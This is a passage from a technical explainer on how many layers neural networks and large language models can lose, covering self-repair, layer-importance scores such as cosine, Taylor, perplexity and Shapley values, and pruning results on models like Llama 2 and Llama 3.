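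The refinement reading can also explain why the blocks at the start of a stage are harder to remove, because those blocks move to a new set of features. It also fits another experiment by Veit and colleagues, in which swapping random pairs of blocks of matching size raised the error only gradually. Neither result follows from the number of paths. The two readings are still compatible, since the residual connection delivers an input to the next block and refinement explains why that input is usable.

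### Training with layers missing

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, skipped residual blocks at random during training. For every batch of images, a random draw sets a switch b for each block to 1 or 0, and the block computes

y = x + b · f(x)

(The full version also sets negative outputs to zero.) The probability that block number ℓ out of L stays active is

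p = 1 − (ℓ / L) × 0.5

so it falls from nearly 1 at the first block to 0.5 at the last. Huang and colleagues protected the early blocks because later ones build on the features they extract. In a network with 54 blocks, about 40 are active on average. After training, all blocks are active, but the network multiplies each block's change by p, because the later weights have adapted to receiving that change only part of the time.

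The method was meant to make very deep networks easier to train. On CIFAR10 it reduced the error rate of a 110-layer ResNet from 6.41 to 5.25 percent, but on ImageNet it brought no gain (21.98 percent, compared with 21.78 without it). To test whether the method also makes blocks easier to remove, Veit and colleagues deleted single blocks from a network trained this way. The network was only slightly more robust than an ordinary ResNet, mainly because it depended less on the blocks that shrink the image. The ordinary network could already do without almost any single block, so there was little room for improvement.

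Random skipping during training matters more when many layers are removed. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, applied a similar method, LayerDrop, to transformers. During training, they skipped each layer with a probability of 0.2. They then removed layers permanently, without any further training. On language modelling, translation and summarization, the shortened models did better than models of the same depth trained from scratch. Transformers trained without LayerDrop performed poorly after the same pruning.

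Fan and colleagues usually removed every other layer. Searching for the best combination, or learning which layers to keep, improved results only marginally, so the choice of layers mattered little for these models. During training, a model with N layers and a skipping probability of p has N(1 − p) active layers on average. By this formula, a 16-layer model that will be cut to 8 layers should be trained with p = 0.5. In practice, the models tolerated more pruning than the formula suggests, and Fan and colleagues recommended 0.5 only for very small final models.

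Ordinary ResNets do well without this training and ordinary transformers do badly, but the experiments removed different amounts. Veit and colleagues removed one block out of 54, while Fan and colleagues removed a large share of a much shallower model. A ResNet that lost 20 of its 54 blocks also failed.

### Later layers make up for the loss

Language models can also withstand damage without being trained for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers in *The Hydra Effect*. It was trained without random layer skipping or dropout, which randomly switches off small parts of a network.

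One study compared two measures of a sublayer's importance. A transformer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. It computes these scores from a vector that is the sum of everything the sublayers have added. As long as the final normalization stays fixed, each sublayer therefore makes a separate contribution to a token's logit, called its direct effect. The total effect is the change in the logit when the sublayer is disabled and the rest of the model responds. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though later layers may also need the missing output.

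The test used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for the sport of the baseball player Honus Wagner. McGrath and colleagues disabled a sublayer by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt, and looked at how the later sublayers' direct effects on the model's top answer changed. The loss triggered two kinds of compensation:

- A later attention sublayer contributed more. For example, after the loss of the attention sublayer in layer 18, the one in layer 20 increased its contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.
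- Late feed-forward sublayers, which normally reduce the top answer's logit, reduced it less. Suppose an early component adds 1 to the logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the early component, the later one has nothing to subtract from, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

This compensation, called self-repair, was strongest for the middle layers, where it restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Removing early sublayers still did a lot of damage, even though their direct effects were tiny. The last layers have few layers after them that could compensate for their loss.

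Factual prompts are a narrow test, and a whole sublayer is a large thing to remove. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore disabled single attention heads on ordinary text and measured

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

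### What final normalization contributes

Some of this repair happens without any other component changing. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a factor proportional to the vector's length. The output of a head that supports the correct answer often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector. Removing that head shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller factor and the remaining components contribute more to the logits.

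For a head with no later components that could respond, Rushing and Nanda derived

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. A scale change of only 2 percent restores 0.19 of the lost 0.5 because it applies to the whole logit.

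Averaged over heads in many layers, normalization made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values. The effect also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in a small model, the normalization factor shrank on 91 percent of the tokens examined when they substituted the head's output on other text, and on all of them when they substituted zero. Bypassing a layer also amounts to substituting zero for its output, so normalization may well make some layers look more dispensable in bypass tests than they are.

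### Does self-repair get weaker in larger models?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured all these contributions together. They had models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. They removed the attention heads that retrieve the right name and recorded the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. When they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits of the margin. Other components supplied 0.51 of this by contributing more. Another 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and now suppressed it less, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

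They then compared six models from the Pythia family, which were all trained on the same text in the same order. In each, they looked at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits to the margin. The smallest model, with 410 million weights, made up for the entire loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38 logits. One reason is that the suppressing heads took 1.1 logits off the margin in the small model, compared with 0.2 in the large one, so the small model had more suppression to release.

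These results concern a few heads and one simple task. But if they also hold for whole layers, self-repair is unlikely to be the main reason large language models still work after losing layers.

### Does the network react to damage?

The word "repair" suggests a mechanism that switches on when a component fails. It would be strange for training to produce one, since the model never loses a component in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculated that training might occasionally break parts of the network and so reward robustness, but they had no evidence for this.

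Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and in each found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). They then measured how much individual later units, such as single neurons, contributed to the right verdict:

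contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is a constant for each unit. If γ is negative, the unit counteracts the signal even in the intact model, and weakening the signal reduces this effect in proportion. A backup that switched on only after a failure would produce a jump or a bend instead of a straight line.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a γ that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these were negative. Ahmad and colleagues selected the units for their connection to words about truth and falsity, so these proportions may not be typical. Straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the response they checked here. Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent is a different measure, but the difference suggests that the role of normalization varies a lot between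 tasks and components.

Whole layers show a similar opposition in ordinary use. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the changes that neighbouring layers add to the vector. In five of seven model families, the cosine similarity between these changes averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. If both changes are equally long, the second layer undoes about a fifth of what the first added. When the researchers strengthened or weakened a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Removing a layer should therefore also shrink the next layer's correction, which would reduce the damage. This can't be the only source of self-repair, because GPT-2 models repair themselves without showing this pattern between neighbouring layers.

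### Two layers that back each other up

A small example shows how layers can replace each other without detecting any damage. Suppose the vector has two entries, a question q and an answer that starts at 0. The correct final answer is q. Two residual layers follow the same rule: each adds q minus the current answer to the answer entry. With q = 5, and with the distance from the correct answer as the loss, the results are as follows:

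| Network | First layer adds | Second layer adds | Final answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| First layer bypassed | – | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Second layer bypassed | 5 | – | 5 | 0 |
| Both bypassed | – | – | 0 | 5 |

Each layer has a necessity of zero, even though only the first contributes to the answer in the intact network. Bypassing either one alone does no harm, but the network can't answer anything when both are bypassed. A third layer that never did anything would also score zero. A harmless removal therefore shows only that the network can work without that layer while all the others are in place, not that the layer was doing nothing.

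The second layer follows the same rule in every row of the table. If the first layer added only 3, the second would add 2, in line with the proportional response that Ahmad and colleagues describe. The example also works with imperfect layers that refine an estimate, as Greff and colleagues proposed. If each layer closes 90 percent of the remaining gap to 5, the intact network outputs 4.95. Bypassing either layer gives 4.5, and bypassing both gives 0. Bypassing one layer therefore raises the loss by 0.45, while bypassing both raises it by 4.95, far more than the 0.9 obtained by adding the two single increases.

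*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in GPT-2-small, using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. Three attention heads help write the correct name, and earlier research had identified eight others as their backups. The intact model favours the right name by a margin of 2.57 logits. Removing the three main heads changes this by only 0.28, but removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and froze the backups they had identified at their normal outputs, the margin fell sharply, so these backups had been making up for the loss. Backup heads may also do other work, since Rushing and Nanda report that the known ones move names in other kinds of text.

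Gong and colleagues look for such backups by measuring the effect of removing each head in the intact model and again after removing the main heads. They then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for ranking by ordinary single removals and 50 percent for chance. They also prove that a completely dormant backup and a useless component can look identical in every measurement made on one component at a time in the intact model. Anyone who wants to remove several layers therefore has to test the remaining ones again after each removal.

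## How is the importance of a language model's layer scored?

There are about 10.5 million ways to remove 8 layers from a language model that has 32, far too many to test one by one, so researchers usually score each layer and remove the lowest-scoring ones. Some scores measure how much a layer changes the vectors that pass through it, while others estimate or measure how much worse the model does without it. Almost all scores depend on calibration data, the texts or questions that researchers run through the model to compute the score.

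### How far a layer turns its input

*PCC* (2026), a paper on restoring the performance of pruned models, lists two scores as widely used. One is the perplexity of the model without the layer. The other is the cosine score, which compares the vector x that enters a layer with the vector y that leaves it:

cosine score = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The score is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Researchers average it over all tokens in the calibration data.

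In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this score Block Influence. They computed it on unlabelled text from books, sorted the layers by score and deleted those with the lowest values. The method is fast because one ordinary run of the model on a text produces the input and output of every layer.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) argue from the residual connections that a layer is dispensable if it turns its input vector only slightly. If a layer adds only a small change to its input, the next layer receives almost the same vector when that layer is removed, so the next layer's output should also stay almost the same.

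Gromov and colleagues wanted to remove whole blocks of neighbouring layers, so they measured the angle across a block. For a block of n layers that begins at layer ℓ, the angular distance is

d = (1/π) × arccos( (x · z) / (‖x‖ ‖z‖) )

where x is the vector that enters layer ℓ and z is the vector that enters layer ℓ + n. The distance runs from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. They used only the last token of each text, because it is the only one whose vector can draw on the whole text. They then removed the block with the smallest distance.

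Single-layer scores cannot replace this measurement. Suppose ten layers each turn the vector by 5 degrees, so each has a cosine score of about 0.004. If all the turns are in the same direction, the block turns the vector by 50 degrees, a distance of 0.28. If half the turns undo the other half, the distance is 0.

Neither score depends on changes in the vector's length. In the toy network from earlier, the vector has a single positive entry, so multiplying it by 3, 1.1 or 2 doesn't change its direction. All three blocks therefore have a cosine score of zero, although their necessities are 4.4, 0.6 and 3.3. Length matters less in a transformer that normalizes the input to each sublayer, but a longer vector still makes later additions relatively smaller. Men and colleagues also scored layers by the size of their change relative to the size of their output, which does depend on length. Pruning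 by this relative magnitude worked nearly as well as pruning by Block Influence.

### Estimates from weights and gradients

Some scores can be computed without data. One is the sum of the absolute values of a layer's weights, used on the assumption that small weights have little effect. Another rule treats the deepest layers as the least important. *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) still includes both among the criteria on which it tests a method for correcting pruned models.

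Taylor scores add information from the gradient, which shows how fast the loss changes as a weight changes. If a weight is 0.5 and the loss rises by 0.2 per unit of that weight, setting the weight to zero should change the loss by about 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The score of a layer is the sum of these estimates:

Taylor score = sum over the layer's weights of |gradient × weight|

The estimate extends the slope at each weight's current value in a straight line to zero, and it treats each weight as if the others stayed fixed. Both assumptions are doubtful for a whole layer, which has roughly 200 million weights in a model with 7 billion.

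Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Shortened LLaMA* that Taylor scores and weight sums both rated the early layers as unimportant, although removing those layers did severe damage. They dealt with this by never removing the first four or the last two layers. Much of the early layers' protection therefore comes from a fixed rule rather than the score.

### Bypassing the layer and measuring the result

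The alternative is to bypass each layer in turn and run the shortened model on the calibration data. The layer's perplexity score is the shortened model's perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the score ranks layers in the same order as necessity does on the same text. The perplexity score needs no labels because the text supplies the correct next tokens. Kim, Kim and colleagues used only ten samples from a collection of books.

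After a fifth of LLaMA-7B's weights were removed and the model was briefly retrained, ranking layers by perplexity gave better perplexity on Wikipedia text than ranking them by the Taylor score with its protected layers (17.7 against 20.2). But the Taylor ranking gave higher average accuracy on seven question-answering tasks (63.5 against 61.9 percent). The same was true for a larger model, Vicuna-13B. So the score that best preserves a model's text prediction may not best preserve its accuracy on questions.

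A different approach compares the outputs of the full and shortened models without asking which is right. One common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

divergence = sum over possible tokens of p × log(p / q)

where p is the probability that the full model gives a token and q is the probability without the layer. In the earlier example, where the probability of the correct option fell from 0.9 to 0.4 but the answer stayed the same, the divergence is 0.55. The criticality score of Gavrikov and colleagues for image classifiers follows the same idea.

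A divergence also counts a change for the better as damage. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, therefore argue for scoring a layer by the accuracy that the model loses without it. Their score is the share of above-chance accuracy that disappears:

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

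Suppose a model answers 65 percent of four-option questions correctly, and 55 percent without a certain layer. Guessing would get 25 percent, so removing the layer reduces accuracy above chance from 40 points to 30, and the layer's relevance is 1 − 30/40 = 0.25. A relevance of 1 means that the model without the layer does no better than guessing, and a negative value means that it does better than the full model. The score treats accuracy below chance as chance. It requires questions with known answers and a full model that beats guessing. It also requires enough questions, because accuracy changes in large steps when there are few. In tests on Llama 3 8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, the scores began to settle at around 500 examples.

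### Shapley values and cornerstone layers

All the measurements so far remove one layer from an otherwise complete model, so they miss layers that back each other up. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages a layer's contribution over many combinations of present layers. For layer i in a model of n layers it is

φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

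Here v(S) is the model's performance with only the layers in S, |S| is the number of those layers, and n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. If layers are added to an empty model in a random order, the Shapley value of layer i is the average improvement in performance from adding layer i.

The two layers that backed each other up in the previous section each have a necessity of zero but a Shapley value of 2.5. Whichever is added first improves the answer by 5, and the other then adds nothing, so each contributes 2.5 on average across the possible orders. A third layer that never did anything has a Shapley value of 0.

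The exact calculation requires measuring the model's performance with every possible combination of layers. In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) treated each attention and feed-forward sublayer as a separate player. Llama 3 8B has 64 sublayers, so there are 2^64 combinations. They therefore removed at most four sublayers at once, and only groups of adjacent ones, which by their formula leaves 248 combinations. They argued that distant layers interact less and that models missing many layers perform no better than guessing.

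The researchers acknowledge that these shortcuts inflate the values. The shortcuts might also bias them, and they hide some of the interactions that Shapley values are useful for capturing. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, the attention sublayer in layer 20 compensated for the loss of the one in layer 18. The smallest group of neighbouring sublayers that includes both has five members, and this method allows at most four.

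On six multiple-choice or yes/no benchmarks, a few early sublayers had far higher values than the rest. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi call them cornerstone layers and checked them by bypassing single sublayers. The sublayer numbers in the table start from 0, and the other figures are percentages:

| Model | Cornerstone sublayers | Top three's share of all Shapley values | Average drop without a cornerstone | Average drop without another sublayer |
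|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Attention 0, feed-forward 0 and 1 | 29.1 | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | Attention 0, feed-forward 0 and 3 | 37.0 | 36.7 | 0.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Attention 0, expert 0 and 1 | 37.5 | 23.5 | 1.3 |

In the two Llama models, bypassing one cornerstone usually reduced performance to chance. Mixtral replaces each feed-forward sublayer with a group of eight alternatives, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. With one cornerstone bypassed, it stayed above chance on five of the six tasks. Since bypassing sublayers one at a time is enough to identify the cornerstones clearly, the Shapley values add little evidence for them. The values would be more useful for ranking the many sublayers whose individual removal lowers performance by a percent or two.

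In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) dropped the restriction to neighbours. They removed random sets of layers, measured the perplexity each time, and trained a small neural network to predict the perplexity for sets they had not tried. They then estimated Shapley values from its predictions. With 12 of 32 layers removed from Llama 2 7B, their ranking gave a perplexity of 38 on Wikipedia text, compared with 158 for ShortGPT's. The advantage in average accuracy over nine benchmarks was much smaller, with 39.5 percent for their ranking and 39.1 percent for ShortGPT's.

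### One-shot and iterative ranking

One-shot ranking scores every layer once and removes the lowest-scoring ones together. Iterative ranking removes only the lowest-scoring layer, scores the remaining layers again, and repeats until enough are gone. Removing 8 of 32 layers by perplexity requires testing 32 shortened models with one-shot ranking and 32 + 31 + … + 25 = 228 with iterative ranking.

One-shot ranking by necessity removes both of the layers that back each other up, which ruins the answer. Iterative ranking removes one of them and then recalculates necessity. The other layer's necessity has by then risen from 0 to 5, so that layer is kept.

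Removing a layer changes the cosine scores of all later layers because they receive different vectors. The scores of earlier layers stay the same because their inputs and outputs do not change. A score based on performance can also change for earlier layers, because the removed layer may have used their output or compensated for their errors.

Hinostroza and colleagues saw such shifts when they pruned Mistral, another 32-layer model, on a set of mathematics problems. Removing layer 23 improved accuracy, and layer 31 then became less relevant. They suspect that layer 31 had been correcting harm done by layer 23. Layer 17 was moderately relevant at first but became highly relevant after some later layers were removed. With eight layers removed, accuracy was 0.44 with iterative ranking and 0.22 with one-shot ranking.

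Iterative ranking can still miss the best combination, because it never takes back a removal. Ding and colleagues give an example with perplexity on a collection of books:

| Layers removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 27 | 14.98 |
| 10 | 14.99 |
| 11 | 15.02 |
| 27 and 10 | 15.45 |
| 10 and 11 | 15.43 |

Both kinds of ranking select layers 27 and 10 for removal, but removing layers 10 and 11 does very slightly less damage. The difference could grow as more layers are removed. *One-for-All Pruning* (2025) reports that an earlier study, *EvoPress*, found that keeping the layers with the higher total score does not always give the better model.

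In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared one-shot ranking with six other search methods on three models with about 8 billion weights each. When they scored layers by perplexity, the more complex methods usually improved on one-shot ranking only slightly, and iterative ranking sometimes did worse. With nine layers removed from Llama 3.1 8B, the average perplexity on three text collections was 49.9 with iterative ranking and 28.2 with one-shot ranking.

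Kim, Yun and colleagues also scored layers by how strongly the model preferred the right answers to commonsense questions. With seven layers removed, iterative ranking lowered the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 62.5 to 61.0 percent but raised that of Qwen3 8B from 55.4 to 61.0 percent. Both results come from a single random seed. The researchers conclude that the choice of score and calibration data affects the result more than the search method does. However, the gain on Qwen3 8B is too large to dismiss iterative ranking in general.

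### A tiny change that decides the answer

The cosine score has a more basic weakness, which no amount of repeated scoring can fix. Suppose a layer turns the vector (10, −0.05) into (10, 0.05). The cosine similarity is

(10 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.05) / (10² + 0.05²) = 99.9975 / 100.0025 ≈ 0.99995

so the cosine score is about 0.00005, and the layer looks almost useless. But suppose a later layer reads the answer from the sign of the second number, with positive for yes and negative for no. Bypassing the layer then changes the answer from yes to no. The first number dominates the angle even though it has no influence on the answer.

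Hinostroza and colleagues prove that this can happen in a transformer, in the most extreme form. Take any set of distinct labelled examples and any positive number ε, however small. Their theorem states that there is a transformer with the following properties:

- It classifies every example correctly.
- One of its intermediate layers has a cosine score of ε, and every other layer has a higher score.
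- Without that layer, it classifies every example wrongly.

The construction requires a later layer to amplify the small change (a "snowball effect"). It also requires some entries of the vector to be irrelevant to the answer, so that other layers can get high scores by making large changes there without contributing anything.

A simplified example from the proof needs only three layers and a vector of three numbers. The model compares only the first two numbers, predicting class A if the first is larger and class B otherwise. In this example, A is always correct and the vector starts as (0, 1, 0).

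| Layer | What it adds | Vector afterwards | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 to the third number | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1 to the first number | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 100 times the first number to itself, and −100 to the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

The full model chooses A. Without layer 2, the first number is still 0 when it reaches layer 3, so multiplying it by 100 leaves it at 0. The vector ends as (0, 1, 0), and the model chooses B. Layer 1 has one of the highest scores, but bypassing it would not change the answer. The complete proof extends this example to any number of classes by giving each class its own entries.

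The theorem shows only that such transformers exist. To find out whether training produces them, one has to compare the scores with the damage in trained models.

### How well the cosine score predicts damage

Hinostroza and colleagues compared each layer's cosine score with the change in accuracy when that layer was removed. They used Pythia, Mistral and OLMo models, all with 32 layers, and ten datasets. If the score is useful, it should have a strongly negative correlation with the change in accuracy, because removing high-scoring layers should lower accuracy most. The correlations were −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. Squaring these values shows that the score accounts for about 21, 5 and 2 percent of the variation in accuracy change.

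The worst case was layer 16 of OLMo, which had a very low cosine score even though removing it lowered accuracy by 66 percent on average over the ten datasets. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, the model without this layer did no better than chance.

Hinostroza and colleagues left out the first two and last two layers of each model because those layers are obviously important. The cosine score would have ranked most of them correctly, so leaving them out makes the test harder for it. The omission may also partly explain why their results differ from those of Men and colleagues, who looked at all layers and found a positive relation between Block Influence and perplexity after removal. For the question-answering datasets, Hinostroza and colleagues also used a different prompt format for the cosine scores than for accuracy, which could have weakened the correlations somewhat.

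They report that the cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8 percent of cases, but this includes many small errors, and a random ranking of 28 layers would be wrong in 96.4 percent of cases. The score was substantially wrong in 53.6 percent of cases. *SimDiff* (2026) also reports problems in practice, where pruning by cosine similarity alone worked unpredictably across architectures and sometimes made performance collapse.

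### What a better ranking costs

Hinostroza and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters for pruning by removing 25 percent of Llama 3 8B separately for each of eight benchmarks. They computed the scores on the benchmark's own training questions, updated them after every removal, and tested the pruned model on new questions without healing. The unpruned model had a mean accuracy of 69.99 percent.

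| Score | Runs of the model to score N layers on T examples | Average time to prune | Mean accuracy after pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | N × T | 4.6 hours | 67.49 |
| Cosine | T | 8.6 minutes | 59.54 |
| Output divergence | (N + 1) × T | 4.8 hours | 57.42 |
| Perplexity | N × T | 4.6 hours | 54.88 |
| Taylor | T, plus T backward passes for the gradients | 10.4 hours | 52.39 |

The times are averages over four other datasets, measured on one graphics processor. Taylor scores took the longest to compute even though they needed fewer runs than most of the others, so the number of runs is only a rough guide to computing time.

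Pruning by accuracy score lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on average, compared with more than 10 for pruning by cosine score. The gap was widest on BoolQ and MMLU. On BoolQ, the model pruned by accuracy scored 84.0 percent, slightly above the full model's 82.0. For Mistral, mean accuracy works out to 70.2 percent for the full model, 67.0 after pruning by accuracy score, and 58.0 after pruning by cosine score.

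This test favours the accuracy score, because that score selects layers by the same quantity the benchmark measures. Its advantage also depends heavily on repeated scoring. With one-shot ranking on Llama 3 8B, its mean falls to 60.6 percent, barely above the 59.9 percent of one-shot cosine ranking. Much of this fall comes from BoolQ, where the one-shot version reached only 52.2 percent. The cosine score gains nothing from repeated scoring, because its values change little as layers are removed.

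The poor result for Taylor scores does not hold everywhere either. In *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026), Taylor ranking beat both cosine and perplexity ranking on a model trained to follow instructions, at both 20 and 40 percent removal. That study used the *Shortened LLaMA* method, which protects the first and last layers, and this may explain some of the difference.

### When the cosine score is good enough

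The cosine score does better when the pruned model's use isn't known in advance. Hinostroza and colleagues also pruned Llama 3 8B once with a single calibration set and tested the result on all eight benchmarks. When the calibration set was C4, a large collection of ordinary web text, the cosine score gave the highest mean accuracy of any score, 59.7 percent. The accuracy score, which here measured how often the model predicted the last token of a text correctly, gave 50.2 percent.

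When the calibration data were a mixture of training questions from all eight benchmarks, the order was reversed. The accuracy score reached 65.0 percent, while the cosine score barely changed, at 60.1 percent. The cosine score responds little to the choice of calibration data, which is an advantage if the data match the later task poorly and a drawback if they match it well.

Computing time matters more for larger models. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that removing half of the layers in Llama 3 70B, using accuracy to choose which ones, would take between 1.1 and 8.5 days on two high-end graphics processors, depending on the dataset. A company that plans to run the smaller model for months could easily spare that time, but a researcher who wants to compare many models or calibration sets might not be able to.

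Healing also reduces the harm from a poor ranking. With 25 percent of Llama 3 8B removed and further training on each task, the average score was 60.5 for accuracy ranking and 59.6 for cosine ranking, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With half of the model removed, the scores were 42.2 and 31.2, so further training no longer made up for the poorer ranking.

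## How many layers can a language model lose?

Many language models lose little accuracy on multiple-choice tests when researchers delete a quarter of their layers, and some models from 2023 still did well with almost half deleted. Deleting far fewer layers can seriously harm a model's ability to write a summary or solve a problem step by step. The number of layers a model can lose therefore depends on the test, as well as on which layers researchers delete and whether they train the model further afterwards.

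### Early results with BERT

In *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020), Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues removed layers from three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 12 layers and over 100 million weights. At the time, researchers normally fine-tuned such a model for a single task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Sajjad and colleagues removed the layers before fine-tuning, so the remaining layers could adapt. They fine-tuned on between 2,490 and 392,702 labelled examples, depending on the task.

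For cuts of four or six layers, removing the top layers (nearest the output) worked better than removing the bottom, middle or alternate layers, or those with a low cosine score. Removing the bottom layers was worst throughout. Removing the top six layers lowered the average score over seven tasks by 2.91 points for BERT, 1.81 for XLNet and 0.89 for RoBERTa. Choosing layers by cosine score worked well on XLNet, where the chosen layers were upper ones, but poorly on BERT, where some were lower ones.

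The number of layers BERT could lose varied with the task. It could lose seven and stay within one point of its original score at recognizing duplicate questions, but only one at judging whether a sentence answers a question. Some of the differences are noise, because two of the test sets had only a few hundred examples. A drop of 5.05 points on one of them was not statistically significant.

Fan and colleagues found that transformers did badly after pruning unless some layers had been dropped during training, a method called LayerDrop. Fine-tuning after pruning seems able to replace much of that training. On two of the three tasks where both were tested, an ordinary RoBERTa cut to six layers and then fine-tuned beat a six-layer version trained with LayerDrop.

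### A quarter of the layers, without retraining

Men and colleagues worked with larger models that write text. They ranked layers by cosine score and deleted layers containing about a quarter of the weights in four models, with no fine-tuning afterward. For Llama 2 13B, this meant deleting ten of 40 layers. The table gives scores before and after pruning. In XSum, the model summarizes a news article in one sentence, and the score measures the summary's overlap with a human-written one.

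| Model | Weights removed (%) | MMLU | HellaSwag | BoolQ | XSum | Average of 13 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.1 | 45.4 → 44.0 | 71.3 → 53.0 | 71.6 → 74.7 | 19.4 → 0.7 | 47.8 → 41.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.6 | 55.0 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 66.6 | 82.4 → 62.5 | 23.5 → 17.6 | 55.1 → 50.5 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 24.2 | 53.9 → 45.8 | 67.6 → 57.0 | 74.1 → 67.8 | 20.8 → 0.0 | 57.7 → 49.1 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 24.7 | 59.5 → 52.1 | 71.1 → 60.6 | 77.9 → 62.5 | 25.0 → 15.1 | 62.3 → 54.4 |

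After pruning, the two Llama models kept nearly all of their accuracy on MMLU. (The paper gives the 13B Llama model's score as 54.7 in its main results and 52.2 in its introduction.) But Llama 2 7B and Baichuan 2 7B could hardly write a usable summary. On BoolQ, both 13B models fell to 62.5 percent, about the score from always giving the more common answer.

Men and colleagues report that the pruned models retained between 85 and 92 percent of their average scores. This measure overstates how much ability the models kept, because it counts points that a model would get by guessing. Llama 2 7B retained 74 percent of its HellaSwag score but only 61 percent of its lead over guessing. On CMNLI, a test with three possible answers, the full model scored 33.0 percent, which is no better than chance, so the pruned model's 32.95 percent counts as almost perfect retention.

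Removing layers can damage a language model without lowering its MMLU accuracy. Men and colleagues removed five of the 32 layers from a version of Llama 2 7B with weights stored at lower precision. MMLU accuracy stayed at 43.17 percent, but perplexity rose from 8.03 to 11.42. The shorter model processed text 10 percent faster.

Removing layers also worked better than making every layer narrower. ShortGPT retained 86 percent of Llama 2 7B's average score, while two narrowing methods retained 73 and 69 percent. Men and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that language models are more redundant in depth than in width. Healing might have narrowed the gap, but none of the models in this comparison received it.

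### Where accuracy collapses

Gromov and colleagues removed more and more layers from seven models to see when performance would break down. The models had between 2.7 and 70 billion weights and between 32 and 80 layers. For each block size, they deleted the block of neighbouring layers with the smallest angular distance, connected the layer before it to the layer after it, then healed the model by training it briefly on web text.

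For healing they used QLoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It builds on LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction to it:

new matrix = W + BA

B and A are thin matrices, so they contain few numbers. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it has 16 million entries. With a rank of 8, B is 4,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,000, so training adjusts only 64,000 numbers. QLoRA saves more memory by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits.

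Gromov and colleagues applied these corrections only to the feed-forward sublayers. They trained for 5,000 steps on web text from C4, using 164 million tokens for the smaller models and 328 million for those with 13 billion weights or more. Each experiment needed only one graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. Llama 2 was originally trained on more than 2 trillion tokens, so healing the 7B model took less than 0.01% as many.

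On MMLU, accuracy stayed nearly flat as layers disappeared and then dropped abruptly to the 25 percent expected from guessing:

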